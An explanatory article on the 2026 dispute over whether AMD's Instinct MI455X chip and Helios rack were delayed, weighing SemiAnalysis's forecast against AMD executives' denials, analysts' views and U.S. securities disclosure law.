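# The dispute over whether AMD's MI455X AI chip was delayed

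## The chip, the rack and the schedule AMD had promised

The Instinct MI455X is the top artificial-intelligence chip that the American company AMD (Advanced Micro Devices) planned for 2026. AMD designed it for Helios, its first computer built as a full rack, which is the size of a large cabinet and holds 72 of the chips working together. On 16 February 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that manufacturing delays would push mass production of Helios into the second quarter of 2027. AMD denied any delay and stood by its target of the second half of 2026. Part of the disagreement is about which event a date refers to, because several months can pass between the first chip AMD sells and the first rack that does useful work for a customer.

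AMD, based in Santa Clara, California, designs processors for personal computers, servers and game consoles. It is the world's second-biggest maker of graphics processors, though its share of the AI chip market is tiny beside Nvidia's (SiliconANGLE, 2026). AMD (2025) listed Anush Elangovan, the executive who publicly answered SemiAnalysis, as its corporate vice president of AI software development.

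SemiAnalysis publishes a partly paywalled newsletter on the chip industry and sells market models. It also runs InferenceX, a free, open-source benchmark that measures how well different chips serve language models and that SemiAnalysis describes as neutral between vendors. The sentence about Helios appeared in an article on a new version of that benchmark. The firm knows AMD well and has often criticized it. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that SemiAnalysis first gave AMD a "0% chance" of closing the gap with Nvidia, raised its estimate six months later, and for many months submitted more bug reports on AMD's software than anyone else.

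### The chip

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind systems such as ChatGPT. Most accelerators descend from graphics processors, so the industry still calls them GPUs. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. According to AMD's white paper on the MI455X, each token takes trillions of calculations and hundreds of billions of memory requests in models with trillions of parameters, the numbers set during training. Fast arithmetic is therefore wasted unless the memory can supply data quickly enough.

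The MI455X combines many separate pieces of silicon, called dies. Eight of them do the calculating. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, makes these compute dies on N2, its 2-nanometre process, and the dies that hold the shared cache on an older 3-nanometre process. Each compute die has 34 processing blocks, of which AMD switches on 32, according to Cozma, Nockert and Nintonito (2026), in *AMD's Instinct MI455X*. Chipmakers commonly include spare blocks so that they can still sell a die with a small flaw.

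Twelve stacks of HBM4, a type of high-bandwidth memory, sit alongside these dies. They hold 432 gigabytes and can deliver 23.3 terabytes per second, up from 288 gigabytes and 8 terabytes per second in the previous top model, the MI355X. Theoretical peak speed in the 4-bit number format now common in AI rises fourfold, to about 40 petaflops (40 million billion operations per second), though real workloads run slower.

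The MI455X belongs to a family of chips that AMD calls the MI400 series in some announcements and the MI450 series in others. The family also includes the MI430X for scientific computing and the MI440X for compact servers with eight chips.

### The rack

Helios is a liquid-cooled, double-width cabinet, 1.2 metres across. It holds 18 compute trays, each with four MI455X chips and one of AMD's EPYC server processors. Six more trays in the middle of the rack hold two Ethernet switches each. Copper cables at the back connect each of the 72 MI455X chips directly to all twelve switches, so any chip can reach any other through a single switch. Together the 72 chips have 31 terabytes of memory and a peak speed of 2.9 exaflops, or 2.9 billion billion operations per second.

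Engineers call these fast links inside the rack the scale-up network, and the slower links between racks the scale-out network. AMD's scale-up links follow UALink, an open standard for connecting accelerators, but in the first Helios racks the UALink traffic travels over Ethernet switches. This arrangement is called UALoE, which is why SemiAnalysis calls the machine "MI455X UALoE72". Its analysts Chen, Patel and Nishball (2025) argue in *AMD Advancing AI* that AMD had merely renamed an older protocol of its own and that the result "is not real UALink".

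Operators link so many chips because the largest models do not run well on a few. Chips that each run part of a model must keep exchanging intermediate results. This traffic is heaviest in mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks ("experts") but use only a few for each token. The experts sit on different chips, so the system must send each token to the chips that hold the experts it needs.

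Chen and colleagues worked out what this meant for the MI355X, which AMD sold in servers of eight. A chip in one server could reach a chip in another only over an Ethernet connection of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second. In Nvidia's 72-chip rack of the time, the GB200 NVL72, any chip could reach any other at 900 gigabytes per second. Their headline figure, that AMD's product was 18 times slower at this exchange, comes from dividing 900 by 50. In the MI455X, AMD raised the speed inside the rack to 1,800 gigabytes per second in each direction.

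AMD had also marketed a cabinet of 128 MI355X chips as a rack-scale solution. Chen and colleagues objected that it was sixteen ordinary servers in one cabinet. In a rack-scale system, the fast network spans the whole rack, so software can treat the rack as one machine. That network gives a model access to 2.3 terabytes of closely linked memory in an MI355X server and more than thirteen times as much in Helios. Not every customer needs that much, and Chen and colleagues thought the eight-chip MI355X server could compete with Nvidia's equivalent for small and medium models. They put its total cost of ownership a third lower.

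Such a rack is also much harder to build. Each MI355X has seven links, one to each of the other chips in its server, so a server has 28 connections. Each MI455X has 36 links, so a Helios rack has 2,592, and each must run from its tray through a connector and a cable to a switch. Power, cooling and networking must also work together at a far higher density than in AMD's earlier servers. The chip itself added to the difficulty because AMD gave the MI400 series input and output lanes that can serve several connection standards. Chen and colleagues, writing eight months before the dispute, called this a path "fraught with engineering risk".

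A rack-scale product also needs more testing. The Next Platform's *AMD Says "Helios" Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track* describes how AMD and its partners test every component, then the components as assembled in the rack, then the finished rack, and rehearse the transport to make sure a rack survives the journey. In August 2024, AMD announced that it would buy ZT Systems, a builder of racks for large data centres, for $4.9 billion to gain people who had done such work. It kept the engineers and sold the factories to the manufacturer Sanmina. The Next Platform also noted that Nvidia's first attempt at rack-scale machines, with its Hopper generation of chips, never came to market apart from one system for Amazon.

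The Next Platform and SemiAnalysis agreed that only three companies had rack-scale systems in use by February 2026. Nvidia had its NVL72 racks, Google had several generations of machines with its own TPU chips, and Amazon's cloud business had systems with its Trainium chips.

### From first silicon to production tokens

"Production" and "shipping" can each refer to several stages in the life of a product like Helios. The first is first silicon, when the first working chips come back from the manufacturer. Next come engineering samples, which are early units for testing. Some go to customers, but nobody relies on them for regular work. In low-volume production, the factory makes the first saleable units in small numbers while engineers are still debugging the line. Output then climbs to the planned rate during the mass production ramp.

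Delivery also happens in stages. AMD ships chips to a rack builder, which assembles and tests the racks and ships them to a data centre. Technicians there install the racks, connecting power, coolant and networks, and the customer then runs its own checks. The rack generates production tokens only after those checks. Production tokens are text generated for real users or paying customers rather than test output.

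A chip can be in mass production while the racks meant to hold it are still being built a few at a time. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, told analysts on 3 February 2026 that the company would record revenue when it shipped to the rack builder, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Advanced Micro Devices Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). AMD can therefore report sales for a quarter in which no customer has a working rack.

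The timeline below is invented, with round numbers, to show how the stages can fall.

| Month | Event | Is the product "shipping"? | Is it in volume? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AMD sends the first saleable chips to the rack builder and books revenue | Yes, as chips | No |
| 3 | The builder sends the first ten racks to a customer | Yes, as racks | No |
| 5 | The customer finishes installing and checking those racks | Yes | No |
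| 6 | The first racks generate production tokens | Yes | No |
| 9 | The builder reaches its planned rate of several hundred racks a month | Yes | Yes |

In month 3, a company spokesman could truthfully say that the product is shipping and an analyst that it is six months from volume. Early shipments can be a small fraction of a real order. Oracle's first order for Helios, 50,000 chips, comes to almost 700 racks, so ten racks would be less than 2% of it.

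### The schedule up to 3 February 2026

AMD previewed Helios at its Advancing AI event on 12 June 2025. In its press release, AMD promised MI400-series chips and projected up to ten times the performance of the previous generation on mixture-of-experts models, but it gave no launch date. The next day, Chen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that MI400 racks could compete with Nvidia's coming Vera Rubin rack in the second half of 2026, the same half-year that AMD would later defend.

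AMD gave its own dates when it announced large orders. In its announcement of 6 October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy six gigawatts of AMD accelerators over several generations (data-centre companies measure such orders by the electric power the machines draw). Deployment of the first gigawatt, of MI450-series chips, was "set to begin in the second half of 2026". AMD's joint release with Oracle of 14 October 2025 gave a narrower date, describing the deployment of 50,000 chips in Helios racks as "starting in calendar Q3 2026 and expanding in 2027 and beyond". Oracle added the usual notice that the timing of its products might change.

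At its meeting for financial analysts on 11 November 2025, AMD gave the same quarter for the rack itself, saying Helios was "targeted for Q3'26 availability" (AMD, 2025). It also named the MI455X as the chip inside the rack. AMD did not define "availability", which could mean anything from a first rack for one customer to racks that any buyer can order.

At the CES trade show in Las Vegas in January 2026, Su presented Helios in what AMD's release of 5 January called an "early look". The release gave no launch date for the rack. The Decoder reported from the show that, according to AMD, the first MI400-series chips would ship that year. This was the easiest promise of the period to keep, since a small shipment in December would satisfy it.

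AMD gave its most detailed account of the schedule, and its last before the dispute, on its 3 February results call. Su told analysts that AMD was "right on track for a second-half launch and beginning of production". She said revenue from the MI450 series would start in the third quarter and "ramp significant volume in the fourth quarter as we get into 2027". The family included an eight-chip version, but she expected the "vast majority" of the 2026 business to be rack-scale systems. She said the OpenAI ramp was also on schedule to start in the second half. Liang and Wang, in *AMD flags 2H26 turning point as MI450 shipments stay on track*, summed up the outlook that month as "launch and volume production in the second half of 2026".

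That summary is fair to what Su said, but it leaves out a difference between her promises. Her fourth-quarter volume forecast was for revenue, which AMD counts when chips reach the rack builder. AMD could therefore meet that forecast with most of its racks unfinished at the end of December. In its announcements with OpenAI and Oracle, AMD committed to more, because a deployment cannot start until racks arrive at a data centre. However, it specified only when deployment would begin, not how quickly it would grow.

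Morgan Stanley analyst Joe Moore asked on the call what could go wrong between having the silicon and turning it into racks. He noted that AMD's competitor had run into problems at that step the year before. Su answered that AMD had already done a lot of testing on both the chips and the racks. "So far, so good," she said, adding that she expected to be on track for the second-half launch.

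## What SemiAnalysis reported and the case for believing it

Thirteen days after Su told Moore that testing was going well, SemiAnalysis published a later date for Helios in one sentence of a long article about other machines. The article, *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026), reports results from running the firm's benchmark on close to 1,000 existing Nvidia and AMD GPUs. It mentions Helios at the end of a passage on why Nvidia's 72-chip racks lower the cost of each token.

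SemiAnalysis forecast "engineering samples and low volume production" of Helios in the second half of 2026. It expected the "mass production ramp and first production tokens" only by the second quarter of 2027, "due to manufacturing delays". It did not name a cause for the delays, say how it had learned of them, or estimate how many racks AMD would build in either period. The Next Platform, which subscribes to the newsletter, quoted the same sentence and gave no further detail.

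### What the forecast commits SemiAnalysis to

SemiAnalysis and AMD partly agreed about the second half of 2026. Low-volume production means saleable racks, so a customer could receive one in November without proving the forecast wrong. AMD's promise of a "beginning of production" in that half-year is also consistent with the forecast. The forecast concerns the rack, and Patel and colleagues gave no separate date for the chip.

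"Manufacturing delays" is much vaguer. It could refer to TSMC's work on the silicon, the packaging of dies and memory into one chip, or the assembly of trays, cables and racks. Patel and colleagues also didn't give the original date from which they measured the delay. The natural candidate is AMD's own target of the second half of 2026, but in *AMD 2.0*, SemiAnalysis's Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) had also expected AMD to bring a rack-scale system to production in that half-year.

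Su had forecast significant volume in the fourth quarter of 2026, two quarters before the SemiAnalysis date. Both gave only quarters, so the gap could be anywhere from just over three months (late December to early April) to almost nine (early October to late June). Su's forecast was for chip revenue and SemiAnalysis's was for finished racks, so some of the gap would exist even if nothing had gone wrong.

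The forecast for production tokens is bolder. In the hypothetical timetable above, the first racks serve real users three months before the builder reaches its planned rate. Patel and colleagues put both events in the same quarter. Their "by" could allow an earlier date, but they also wrote "only", which suggests they meant "not until". If they are right, a rack finished in August 2026 would do no regular work for a customer for at least seven months.

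This is also the easiest part of the forecast to check, because one Helios rack serving paying customers before April 2027 would refute it. The mass production ramp is harder to check because nobody has defined how many racks a month would count as one. AMD later announced that OpenAI expected to bring Helios online from the fourth quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the forecast.

### How the press retold it

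AMD's shares fell as much as 5% on Tuesday 17 February, the day after the article appeared, and were still down about 2.5% at midday. In *Why AMD stock slipped as much as 5% today*, Roshan (2026) attributed the fall to reports of a delay. Roshan wrote that AMD's engineers were working to resolve "technical issues" with the MI455X chip, and that this would hurt Helios shipments. Patel and colleagues had written about the rack and mentioned neither engineers nor technical issues. Roshan also relayed an unenthusiastic assessment of AMD from Gil Luria, an analyst at DA Davidson who had recently begun covering the company, so investors may have had other reasons to sell.

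Other outlets described a different event or a different length of delay. Killian's headline, *AMD Says Report Of Delayed Instinct MI455X AI Accelerator Launch Is Total BS*, refers to a late launch, but SemiAnalysis had reported a late production ramp, and AMD could launch Helios with a handful of racks. Killian is more careful in the article itself, which mentions that SemiAnalysis still expected low-volume production in 2026. The "BS" in the headline came from Elangovan's reply to an investor who had posted about the SemiAnalysis article.

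Zuhair wrote in *The Race for Who Has the Best AI Infrastructure Heats Up* that large-scale deployments would come with "almost a year's delay". That figure requires counting from the first day of the half-year AMD gave to the last day of the quarter SemiAnalysis gave, but AMD had never promised large-scale deployments in July 2026.

Patel and colleagues did not give a cause for the delay, so reporters also looked for one. Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* quotes the sentence in full and guesses, explicitly, that UALink might be to blame. It cites Jitendra Mohan, chief executive of the connectivity company Astera Labs, who expected the first UALink customer systems to ramp in 2027. But the same article acknowledges that the first Helios machines would use Ethernet switches instead, so late UALink switches could not delay them. The Next Platform reported a separate rumour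 about a thermal problem in the rack and did not attribute it to SemiAnalysis.

Only Zuhair attributed a cause to someone at SemiAnalysis. Zuhair reported that Dylan Patel, the firm's founder and the first-named author of the benchmark article, said AMD was having trouble with "N2 integration", meaning the move to TSMC's 2-nanometre process. According to Zuhair, Patel was also sure that the schedule would slip to the second quarter of 2027. Zuhair did not quote a post or say where Patel had written this. The explanation that follows, about microscopic defects in TSMC's new type of transistor and electrical resistance in the UALink connections, is Zuhair's own. In it, Zuhair mislabels UALink as a scale-out link, although it connects chips within a rack.

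Someone at SemiAnalysis probably defended the forecast on X. Elangovan's post, as Tom's Hardware quoted it, began "Well, your assessment is still wrong", which reads like part of a longer exchange, but none of these reports quotes the other side. The N2 explanation is therefore a second-hand remark from one outlet. The published forecast does not depend on it, because a problem with cables or rack assembly would also count as a manufacturing delay.

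### The firm's record

Patel and colleagues published no evidence for the date, so the case for believing them depends on how SemiAnalysis gathers information and how often it has been right. The firm calls itself "the recognized authority on the semiconductor supply chain" in *Dylan Patel*, its profile of its founder. That is advertising, but supply-chain research can reveal a delay early. A builder that plans to assemble hundreds of racks a month has to order cables, connectors and switches well ahead. If it postpones those orders, the suppliers find out before investors do, and analysts who talk to the suppliers can work out the new schedule. The analysts can also be wrong, since the builder may have changed supplier or still have stock.

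SemiAnalysis seems to know the parts of this rack in detail. Shan and colleagues, who cited "supply chain checks" when they reported a slow ramp in July 2026, estimated that the copper backplane in one Helios rack costs $44,352. They estimated that the flyover cables, which carry signals above a circuit board instead of through it, cost another $24,576.

The firm also has contacts among the buyers. Patel and colleagues named Oracle and OpenAI among the companies that had reproduced, validated or supported their benchmark. Both had announced large orders for AMD's new chips and would have known when to expect delivery, though nothing indicates that either was the source.

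The best evidence in the firm's favour is its earlier prediction about the network inside Helios. In June 2025, Chen and colleagues wrote that the rack would use Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 Ethernet switches because the UALink switches from Marvell and Astera Labs would not be ready by late 2026. Eight months later, Mohan's remark about 2027 confirmed that reason. *AMD Enters the Execution Phase of its Full-stack AI Strategy*, by the market research firm TBR, confirms that the first configuration of Helios uses UALoE switch trays. AMD had revealed part of this by calling its protocol UALink over Ethernet. Still, Chen and colleagues correctly judged more than a year ahead what several suppliers could deliver, and the February forecast required the same kind of judgement.

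The firm's account of the MI325X, an AMD accelerator from two generations before the MI455X, is weaker support. Patel and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that AMD had begun shipping it only that quarter. By then Nvidia's competing H200 had been on sale for about nine months, and its successor, Blackwell, was in mass production. Customers saw better value in Blackwell, and AMD sold "minimal volumes" of the MI325X. SemiAnalysis said it had been warning of weak demand for a year.

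Tom's Hardware's *Limited scalability of AMD's Instinct MI325X limits scale of its sales* repeated SemiAnalysis's findings without checking them independently. The comparison with Helios is also loose. SemiAnalysis measured the MI325X's lateness against a rival product, not against a date AMD had promised. The chip's main problem was a lack of buyers, whereas AMD had large orders for Helios before it built the first production rack.

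The firm has made mistakes about AMD too. Chen and colleagues expected all the large cloud companies they discussed, including Microsoft, to deploy the MI355X, but a year later Shan and colleagues reported that Microsoft had skipped it. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues expected AMD's first rack-scale products to come in versions named for 64 and 128 chips, but AMD settled on 72, the figure SemiAnalysis was using by June.

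The most relevant miss concerns Helios, AMD's rack. Twice in 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that Helios could compete with Nvidia's rack in the second half of 2026, which would take more than a few early units. Its February forecast conflicts with those earlier ones, so the firm has misjudged the product's timing at least once. If the February forecast is right, the earlier ones were too optimistic by about half a year. But SemiAnalysis probably had some new information, because it gave up a published view that agreed with AMD's.

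SemiAnalysis has corrected itself about Nvidia, but the correction concerned speed, so it is little evidence of how well the firm predicts dates. In 2024 Nvidia promised that its GB200 rack would run models up to 30 times faster than the previous generation. SemiAnalysis objected that this figure compared a worst case for the old chips with a reasonable case for the new ones. In the February 2026 article, Patel and colleagues measured a gain of up to 98 times at one setting and wrote that Nvidia had promised too little.

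SemiAnalysis's track record is better on designs and parts than on how many units a customer will buy or when a finished system will arrive in volume. That record makes it fairly believable that some part of building Helios was running late, but it gives much less support to the second quarter of 2027 as the exact date.

### Its interests

SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, who pay for information that others do not have. A forecast that contradicts a company's guidance is worth more to them than one that repeats it. This gives the firm a reason to be bold, but it also has to be careful because clients who trade on bad forecasts stop paying. SemiAnalysis probably was not trying to attract attention with the Helios forecast, since it put the forecast in the middle of a benchmark article. That placement might also mean that nobody took much care over the wording.

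SemiAnalysis has ties to both companies through its benchmark. Patel and colleagues thanked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for access to the company's newest racks and to servers with every GPU it had made in the past four years. They thanked Su and Elangovan for supporting the project, and AMD's engineers for helping to fix bugs. Some of Nvidia's help was hardware that the benchmark could not have covered otherwise, so a sceptical reader might suspect the firm of favouring Nvidia.

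The article itself shows little sign of one. Patel and colleagues found AMD's MI355X "quite competitive" with Nvidia's B200 when both ran a model across several servers in an 8-bit number format, using SGLang, an open-source program for serving models. On one model, AMD had almost doubled its throughput in less than two months. They harshly criticized AMD's results when its software had to combine several advanced techniques, and put AMD more than six months behind on such workloads. They also called Nvidia's 75% gross margin "insane" and blamed AMD's slow software for letting Nvidia keep it.

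SemiAnalysis also has unusually good access to AMD's leadership. When it published a critical article on AMD's software in December 2024, Su contacted the firm within hours, and it presented its findings to her at seven the next morning. Shan and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they met Elangovan and another senior executive, Vamsi Boppana, every couple of months. In the February article, Patel and colleagues passed on what they had heard about AMD's software plans for the weeks after Chinese New Year. They were therefore in a good position to ask AMD about the Helios date before publishing, but if they did, they did not print the answer.

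## What AMD answered and the case for believing it

AMD's first public replies came from Anush Elangovan, the head of its AI software. He posted on X that the MI455X was "right on target for shipments in 2H 2026", regardless of what SemiAnalysis said, and later wrote, "BS. Right on target for H2 2026." Killian quotes both posts. Tom's Hardware quotes another, "Well, your assessment is still wrong", in which Elangovan again gave the second half of 2026 as the target.

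All three posts could be true even if SemiAnalysis had its dates right, because SemiAnalysis also expected low-volume production in that half-year. Killian noted that "shipments" could refer to almost any stage, and thought the most generous reading was that AMD would ship finished MI455X chips to customers. Even that reading covers only the chip, while SemiAnalysis's forecast was about the rack.

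Elangovan was also an unusual source on manufacturing. Patel and colleagues described him in 2025 as the main leader of AMD's developer relations, focused on talking to outside programmers on Twitter and at events, which explains why he answered a critic on X. His teams write software for the new chips, so he probably knew whether the early silicon worked, but he had less reason to know how many racks a builder could finish in November.

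### Norrod's stronger claim

Forrest Norrod, who runs AMD's data-centre business, committed himself to much more on a conference call held after the SemiAnalysis article appeared. New Street Research, an investment research firm, hosted the call, and The Next Platform listened in because the reported delay puzzled its writers.

Norrod first rejected the rumour that Helios was overheating. He said that AMD had "no significant thermal issue" and had some time ago removed the risk in the cooling design, from single components up to the whole rack. He then turned to what he thought was the real question, when output would rise. He said that both the silicon and the rest of the system were where AMD had expected, and that AMD was "highly confident of ramping Helios in high volume in the second half".

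Norrod's claim directly contradicts SemiAnalysis. He named the rack, promised high volume and gave a deadline. If AMD's partners had built only a few dozen racks by the end of December 2026, he would have been wrong, even though Elangovan would still have been right about shipments. Norrod's claim leaves some room for argument, since he gave no number for "high volume" and a ramp can begin well before it reaches its planned rate. But Oracle's first order was for almost 700 racks, so nobody could reasonably describe ten racks a month as high volume.

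AMD was more cautious in writing. In a 2026 document for investors, written after it had expanded its partnership with Meta, AMD said it was "on track to begin production shipments in the second half of 2026". It gave the same period for the first shipments for a one-gigawatt deployment at Meta. SemiAnalysis could have agreed with both statements, because a company can begin production shipments with a single rack. The difference may be only legal caution, since companies usually check the wording of such documents more carefully than remarks on a call. Still, the evidence that AMD committed to high volume in 2026 is mainly Norrod's remark and Su's forecast of significant revenue in the fourth quarter.

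### Huang's engineering case

Doug Huang said on the same call that AMD was so confident because it had dealt with many of the usual causes of delay before the real chips existed. Huang co-founded ZT Systems, the rack-building company that AMD bought, and now leads AMD's data-centre platform engineering.

Cooling is his clearest example. Rack designers normally can't test the cooling system until the chips come back from the manufacturer. AMD's engineers instead used hot plates with the size and heat output of the planned processor to check whether the part would fit and whether the coolant would carry the heat away. If something was wrong, they could change the tray or the pipes while TSMC was still making the silicon. Huang called this "early risk retirement".

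AMD also ran many of these steps at the same time, using mock-ups to start later steps such as the trial shipments early. A cautious company would finish the chip, then design the tray around it, then build a rack, and finally work out how to manufacture and ship it. Su had made a similar point to analysts on 3 February, saying that customers were suggesting tests so that AMD could do more testing in parallel.

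Huang attributed all this to lack of time. "The factories nowadays are really extensions to the labs," he said, because development now moves too fast to do everything in series. That counts partly against him, because although parallel work saves months when the mock-ups are accurate, engineers discover inaccurate ones late and may then have to redo several steps at once.

The team's experience is a better reason for confidence. The Next Platform pointed out that Helios was AMD's first rack-scale design but not ZT's, and that Meta, which worked with AMD on the double-width rack, had been involved in open designs for data-centre hardware since 2011. The Next Platform was also fairly sure that Sanmina would build the first Helios racks. Sanmina had bought ZT's factories, so the people who knew how to build such machines would still be building them. AMD's *Form 10-K/A* (2026), an amended annual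 report, calls Sanmina the company's "preferred partner" for manufacturing complex AI systems.

All of this supports what Norrod said about the design, but it is much weaker evidence about output. A hot plate does no calculations and sends no data, so it cannot reveal a bad connection or a fault in the silicon. It also cannot show how many good chips TSMC will get from each wafer, or whether suppliers can deliver enough memory, cables and connectors.

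Even a complete, working rack would not show that AMD could build them in volume. Each Helios rack has 2,592 links between its chips and switches. If each link had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being faulty when the rack came off the assembly line, and the faults were independent, about 77% of racks would have no faulty links. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, only about 7% would. These rates are only illustrative. In either case, engineers could repair a prototype by hand until every link worked, but a factory that had to repair 93 of every 100 racks would have serious trouble producing them in volume.

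### The analysts who sided with AMD

Investors had heard about a delay before SemiAnalysis published its benchmark article. According to Parameter, AMD's shares fell on a Friday after SemiAnalysis had "reportedly suggested" that the MI450 series was behind schedule. AMD was due to report its results the following week, so that Friday was 30 January, more than two weeks before the article. The earlier rumour might be why Elangovan wrote that the firm's assessment was "still" wrong.

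Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, defended AMD that day. His team had looked for evidence of a delay and found none. He argued that AMD had already completed the tape-out of Venice, its next server processor, on TSMC's N2 process and shipped samples. Tape-out is when a chip designer sends the finished design to the manufacturer. Since the MI450 series also uses N2, Rakers concluded that its development was on schedule. He expected volume production to start in the second half of 2026, with most shipments in the fourth quarter, and he told investors to treat the fall in the share price as a chance to buy.

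The Venice samples are evidence against one explanation of the delay. Zuhair had reported, second-hand, that AMD was having trouble moving to N2. Working samples of another AMD chip on that process make a general failure less likely. But Venice is a server processor, and the MI455X is a different design with twelve stacks of memory beside its dies. A company can also make samples on a process long before it can make large numbers of chips. Rakers's evidence also doesn't cover the cables, the switches or the assembly of the racks.

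He was responding to a rumour about the chips before SemiAnalysis published its more specific forecast on 16 February, so he could not have taken that forecast into account. He did correctly predict that AMD would reaffirm its schedule with its results. Su reaffirmed it on the call when he asked her about demand for the MI455X and Helios.

Other support for AMD's schedule came largely from AMD. Liang and Wang, for example, reported that Su was confident a supply shortage would not delay deliveries.

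Financial forecasts are a little more informative because analysts had a month to react to SemiAnalysis. Negi (2026), in *AMD's next-generation AI chips set to power 2026 data center growth*, reports that the consensus on 17 March was for the MI400 series to bring in about $7.2 billion in 2026, roughly a quarter of AMD's data-centre sales. Analysts evidently expected AMD to ship more than a handful of chips. They could still have believed SemiAnalysis about the racks, since AMD records the revenue when it ships chips to the rack builder.

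### Would AMD have had to disclose a delay?

The Next Platform made a legal argument for believing AMD. The company reported its results on 3 February without mentioning a delay. A delay to Helios would have been material, meaning important enough to affect investors' decisions, so hiding one would have put AMD in trouble with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The Next Platform allowed for one exception, that the problem might have arisen after 3 February.

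The January rumour makes that exception unlikely. If SemiAnalysis was already suggesting on 30 January that the chip would be delayed, its information was older than AMD's results. Norrod also repeated the denial after the article came out, so a problem discovered in mid-February would not explain what he said.

A long delay would also clearly have been material. Analysts expected $7.2 billion from the MI400 series, equal to about a fifth of AMD's 2025 revenue. A delay limited to rack assembly would have been less clearly material, because AMD could have kept shipping chips to the rack builder and recording sales until the builder had more than it could use.

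#### The duty to report known trends

Item 303 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires companies to describe, in their periodic filings, "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on revenue or income. AMD made one such filing, its annual *Form 10-K*, the day after its results. In the overview, AMD wrote that it had "previewed" Helios in 2025 and had agreed to supply OpenAI. The overview gave no date for the rack or the OpenAI deployment, and it mentioned no delay.

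AMD later amended the filing to correct two PC processor figures it had swapped by mistake. It said the new version did not account for anything that had happened since 4 February, so the amendment adds no further reassurance.

The rule applies only to what a company knows. If a cable supplier had fallen six weeks behind but AMD's managers believed they could make up the time, they might have decided that a material effect was not reasonably likely and said nothing. SemiAnalysis might have heard about the same delay and expected it to get worse. AMD's silence is therefore evidence about what its managers believed in early February, and they could have been honestly mistaken.

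#### Silence and half-truths

Shareholders do not always have a case for fraud when a company breaks Item 303. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored a heavy fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit for ships' fuel, which threatened that business, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When it announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its shares fell 41%. Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which forbids false statements and omissions that make a company's statements misleading.

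The court ruled unanimously that pure silence does not break that rule, even when another rule required the company to speak. A company does break it by telling a half-truth, which is a statement made misleading by what it leaves out. The SEC can still punish a company for violating Item 303, so The Next Platform was right that AMD would have had reason to fear the regulator.

AMD had not been silent, however, which strengthens The Next Platform's argument. Su had told Moore on the February call that testing was going well. In the transcript published by MarketBeat (2026), Jean Hu, the finance chief, also takes the MI450's fourth-quarter ramp for granted when she discusses profit margins. If the tests had already revealed a fault that would delay the chip by two quarters, Su's answer would have been a half-truth, and both shareholders and the SEC could have sued.

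#### The protection for forecasts

American law gives companies much more freedom when they talk about the future. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, a forecast that turns out to be wrong is generally protected if the company gave meaningful warnings with it. Courts have applied this protection to wording almost identical to AMD's.

In 2017 Tesla said it was on track to make 5,000 Model 3 cars a week. It missed the goal and shareholders sued. They argued that two employees had told Elon Musk, the chief executive, that the deadline was impossible, and that workers had built the few finished cars by hand. The federal appeals court that covers California, AMD's home state, ruled for Tesla in January 2021. Mondaq's *Shareholders Cannot Sue Corporate Officers For Forward-Looking Projections That Don't Pan Out* explains that the judges treated "on track" as a statement about the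 future, and that a plan and the assumptions behind it were not enough to make Tesla liable. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) notes that the court regarded the warnings from factory staff as an internal business disagreement.

In its results release of 3 February, AMD (2026) listed among its risks its ability to introduce products on time, the ability of outside manufacturers to make enough of them, and the share of working chips it would get from production. Such problems could have delayed Helios, but nearly every chipmaker publishes a list like this, so it is no sign that AMD knew of one. Still, the warnings meant that Su could call a second-half launch "on track" with little legal risk, even if some of her engineers doubted it.

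The law therefore gives little reason to believe AMD's date, but more reason to believe its statements about the present, such as Su's remark about the tests and especially Norrod's remark that Helios had no significant thermal problem. If such a statement were false, it would have been hard to defend as a forecast. The word "significant" left Norrod some room, but he had no obvious need to add that AMD had dealt with the risk long before. He could have just repeated that the product was on track.

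### AMD's interests and its record

AMD had strong reasons to defend its date for as long as it could. Customers choosing between Helios and Nvidia's next rack had to plan buildings and power supplies well ahead, and admitting a delay could have sent some of them to Nvidia. Investors were already counting on the product. Tim Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, told Su on the February call that they expected about $14 billion from AMD's data-centre GPUs in 2026, most of it late in the year.

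As part of its deal with OpenAI, AMD gave the company a warrant, or right, to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. That is almost 10% of the shares outstanding in January 2026. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it buys AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches certain targets, and it had earned none of it by the end of 2025. A late Helios could delay those purchases and lower the share price. OpenAI would lose from that too, so its public support for AMD's schedule is less independent than a customer's would normally be.

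These interests also gave AMD a reason to avoid a promise it expected to break within months, because OpenAI, Oracle and Meta would all know whether their racks had arrived. Norrod could have said only "on track", as AMD did in writing, but he also promised high volume, which suggests that he believed it.

AMD's record gives Elangovan only limited support. In its annual report, AMD says it has moved to releasing a new accelerator every year, starting with the MI350 series in 2025, and it did so again in 2026. AMD gives 23 July 2026 as the launch date of the MI455X. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026), a press release from the same day, describes the Helios rack as "now in production". That was within the second half of the year, as Elangovan had promised, and within the third quarter, AMD's November 2025 target for the rack's availability. By February, AMD's executives were defending a target of the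 second half of the year, which gave them three more months than the November target, although Su still expected the first revenue in the third quarter.

However, meeting a launch date is weak evidence about manufacturing, because a company chooses the date of its own event and can hold it with only a few finished machines. AMD's earlier accelerators are not a much better guide to Helios, because AMD had never had to deliver hundreds of racks that each make 72 chips work as one machine.

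## Whether Helios had a production problem

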